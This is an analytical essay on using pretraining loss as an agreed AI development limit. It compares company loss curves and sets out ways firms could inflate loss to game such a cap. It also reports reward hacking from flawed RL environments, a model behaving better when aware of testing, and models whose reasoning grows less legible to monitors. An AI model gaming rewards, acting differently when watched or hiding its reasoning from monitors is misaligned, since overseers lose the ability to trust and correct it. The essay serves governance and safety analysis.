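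Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that does not make its models better predictors. As Faisal reports, Kaplan warns that each company uses its own data and its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Expressing each fall as a percentage removes a constant difference in units, and the two companies happened to release models at convenient times for such a comparison:

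| Period | Fall in OpenAI's loss | Fall in Anthropic's loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | 4% | 11% |
| February 2025 to autumn 2026, released models | 13% | 15% |
| February 2025 to November 2026, including internal models | 16% | 19% |

Anthropic's loss fell somewhat faster in the second period, but far less than seven times faster. OpenAI's fell about as much as Anthropic's after lagging well behind. This fits gw's story of a company catching up, along with a milder acceleration at both. The percentages are still only a rough comparison, because they don't correct for the difference in test data. If the floor were 0.60 on OpenAI's code and 0.10 on Anthropic's text, OpenAI's 13% drop would have closed 42% of its mimicry gap, and Anthropic's 15% drop only 23%.

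Among the seven models from 2026 with an AECI score, a lower loss nearly always goes with a higher score. The exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. It scored 3.6 points below Fable 5.2 at almost the same loss. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Over a few months, a falling loss is therefore a reliable sign that scores are generally rising, but it does not determine how much they rise from one model to the next.

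Public information also lags behind internal models. In November, Anthropic's best released model had a loss of 0.237, about the same as the internal model from August, so an estimate of the company's loss based only on released models would have been about three months out of date.

### A limit that developers agree not to cross

Pachocki proposes that developers set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. A company that reached a limit could keep selling and post-training its existing models, but would not train a base model that predicted text better.

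Laws already use training compute for a similar purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model by a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, according to 机器之心, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single training run. A limit on loss would avoid this problem, because better algorithms lower loss just as more compute does.

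Loss is also attractive to a regulator because it covers many abilities in one number and, unlike benchmarks, does not reach a maximum score. It can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, list four difficulties that Pachocki's own post names:

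- Companies' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss is detached from evaluations that someone could act on. It does not tell a regulator whether a model can, say, break into a power station.
- Progress outside pretraining does not count.
- Nobody knows the floor, and so nobody knows how much further the loss can fall.

They think an independent body could fairly easily solve the first difficulty with a shared test set. The body would have to keep the set secret, renew it, and report bits per byte, since companies use different tokenizers. The second and fourth difficulties make it hard to decide at which loss to stop. Larsen and colleagues are not much troubled by them, because they believe developers should slow down immediately, whatever the current loss. That answer will not satisfy someone who wants a limit tied to a particular danger, but the evidence linking losses to abilities is too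 weak to help much in setting one.

The third difficulty, also the first of Kaplan's three drawbacks, is that a loss limit doesn't restrict capability gained through post-training. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov estimates that a cap might at best halve the pace of progress. If post-training alone can produce a superhuman AI researcher, as Larsen and colleagues think plausible, that system could then build even more capable ones while staying within the cap.

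### How a company could raise its loss on purpose

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can make its model's loss look worse with almost no reduction in capability. Larsen et al. and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token that contains a Z, and $-\log 0$ is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the average loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, since it could choose other words.

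A milder trick would get a model within most limits. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability by 0.9 and gives the remaining 10% to a token that never occurs in real text. The loss rises by $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, at every position. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would become 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's level, and the developer could restore the original model by ignoring the extra token when generating text.

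An auditor would quickly spot either trick. Kaplan's examples are harder to judge because companies might do the same things for honest reasons:

- Developers usually shrink the size of the training updates near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change this schedule, record a higher loss, and recover the ability later.
- It could train the model on additional objectives alongside next-token prediction, or use text diffusion, which does not predict tokens in order.
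- It could leave a mismatch between the format of its training data and the format of the test.

None of this has to make the model weaker after reinforcement learning, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, to get a low ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its product, and an auditor could catch the lie.

Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They concede that it may be unclear whether a company is gaming the standard when it adopts a new objective, an odd tokenizer, or data that makes the loss worse in a way that is hard to undo. They still expect auditors to notice the worst cases, and think developers could amend the standard as new tricks appear.

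### More reinforcement learning, and its risks

The third drawback Kaplan names is that a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models, which could be more dangerous. A company might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not apply.

The danger comes from flawed rewards. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If one environment rewards a shortcut, heavy training can make the model habitually chase scores. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

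Kaplan also offers evidence that better base models respond better to alignment training. Anthropic put four models through the same round of post-training, then ran an automated audit that scored misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
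| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to being tested. The argument also has a gap, because the comparison varies the base model and keeps the post-training the same, whereas the worry about a cap is about companies keeping the base model and increasing the reinforcement learning. Anthropic could test that directly by training one base model with several different amounts of reinforcement learning.

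Lower loss also creates a safety risk, because models that reason better without written steps leave less for a human or a monitoring program to read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that the models used for monitoring also improve, and considers it riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. The risk from lower loss depends largely on whether monitors improve as fast as the models they watch, which Kaplan's figures do not measure.

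### Progress that waits behind the cap

Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while a cap was in force. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. Someone could leak or steal the methods. If developers relaxed the cap or one of them broke it, any company no longer following it could catch up very quickly.

Based on OpenAI's figures, if developers froze the loss at 0.732 for six months while research continued at the 2026 rate, OpenAI could then train a model with a loss of about 0.65. That would skip the range from 0.70 to 0.68, where Pachocki expects new abilities, leaving no models in between to study. Lowering the permitted loss in small steps would avoid the jump, but only if companies kept to each step.

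Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If companies move computing power from capabilities to safety, they can move it back, and if they delay releases, stronger models accumulate inside the company. Pachocki's plan creates less overhang than a cap on all abilities would, since post-training may continue. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevented. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too, but that would be much harder to enforce because a new algorithm can begin as an idea and a few small experiments.

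They think other ways of slowing AI would be better, but on balance they support the proposal even as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's post does not say who that would be.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements of finished systems: their general ability on an index such as the ECI; their ability to evade monitoring; and how much they speed up AI research and how far humans remain involved in it. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having such evaluators. Kaplan would also support an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait some days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

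These measurements address the danger that concerns both companies, AI improving itself without human oversight. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise plans to watch how much of the work of developing models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. But the alternative comes later than a cap on loss, because evaluators can measure a system only after the company has built it, and by then a thief could steal it.

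A company can also slow down without choosing a metric. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to improve its security and its models' alignment. Nobody can get around a start date by changing a tokenizer. But a fixed delay ends whether or not the work is finished, and it doesn't limit how capable the next model can be.

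A cap on loss and tests of finished systems work best together. The cap would stop a company from training a much stronger base model before anyone had tested the last one, and the tests would detect progress that doesn't show up in the loss.

### What to ask for when shown a loss curve

The most useful addition to either company's chart would be a second curve, for the same models on a different kind of text. If OpenAI's loss on scientific papers bends in February 2026 as its loss on code does, Ord's objection about training on code loses most of its force. Beyond that, a reader should ask for:

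- the size and age of the test set, an error bar, and the share of the text that AI wrote
- losses in bits per byte, or at least a list of the points at which the tokenizer changed
- every large base model, including internal and abandoned ones, placed at the date when its training ended
- the same losses plotted against training compute, as Raschka requests, to show how much of a fall came from better methods
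- a range for the entropy floor on that text, since a drop of 0.1 means little until one knows how much gap was left
- scores for the post-trained version of each model, with the amount of computation it used to answer

If a company predicts what a model will be able to do at a given loss, it should publish the list of tasks, with a probability for each, before it trains the model. If it offers the loss curve as evidence that it is respecting a limit, an outsider needs to test the model itself, with access to the training code and permission to train the model further.
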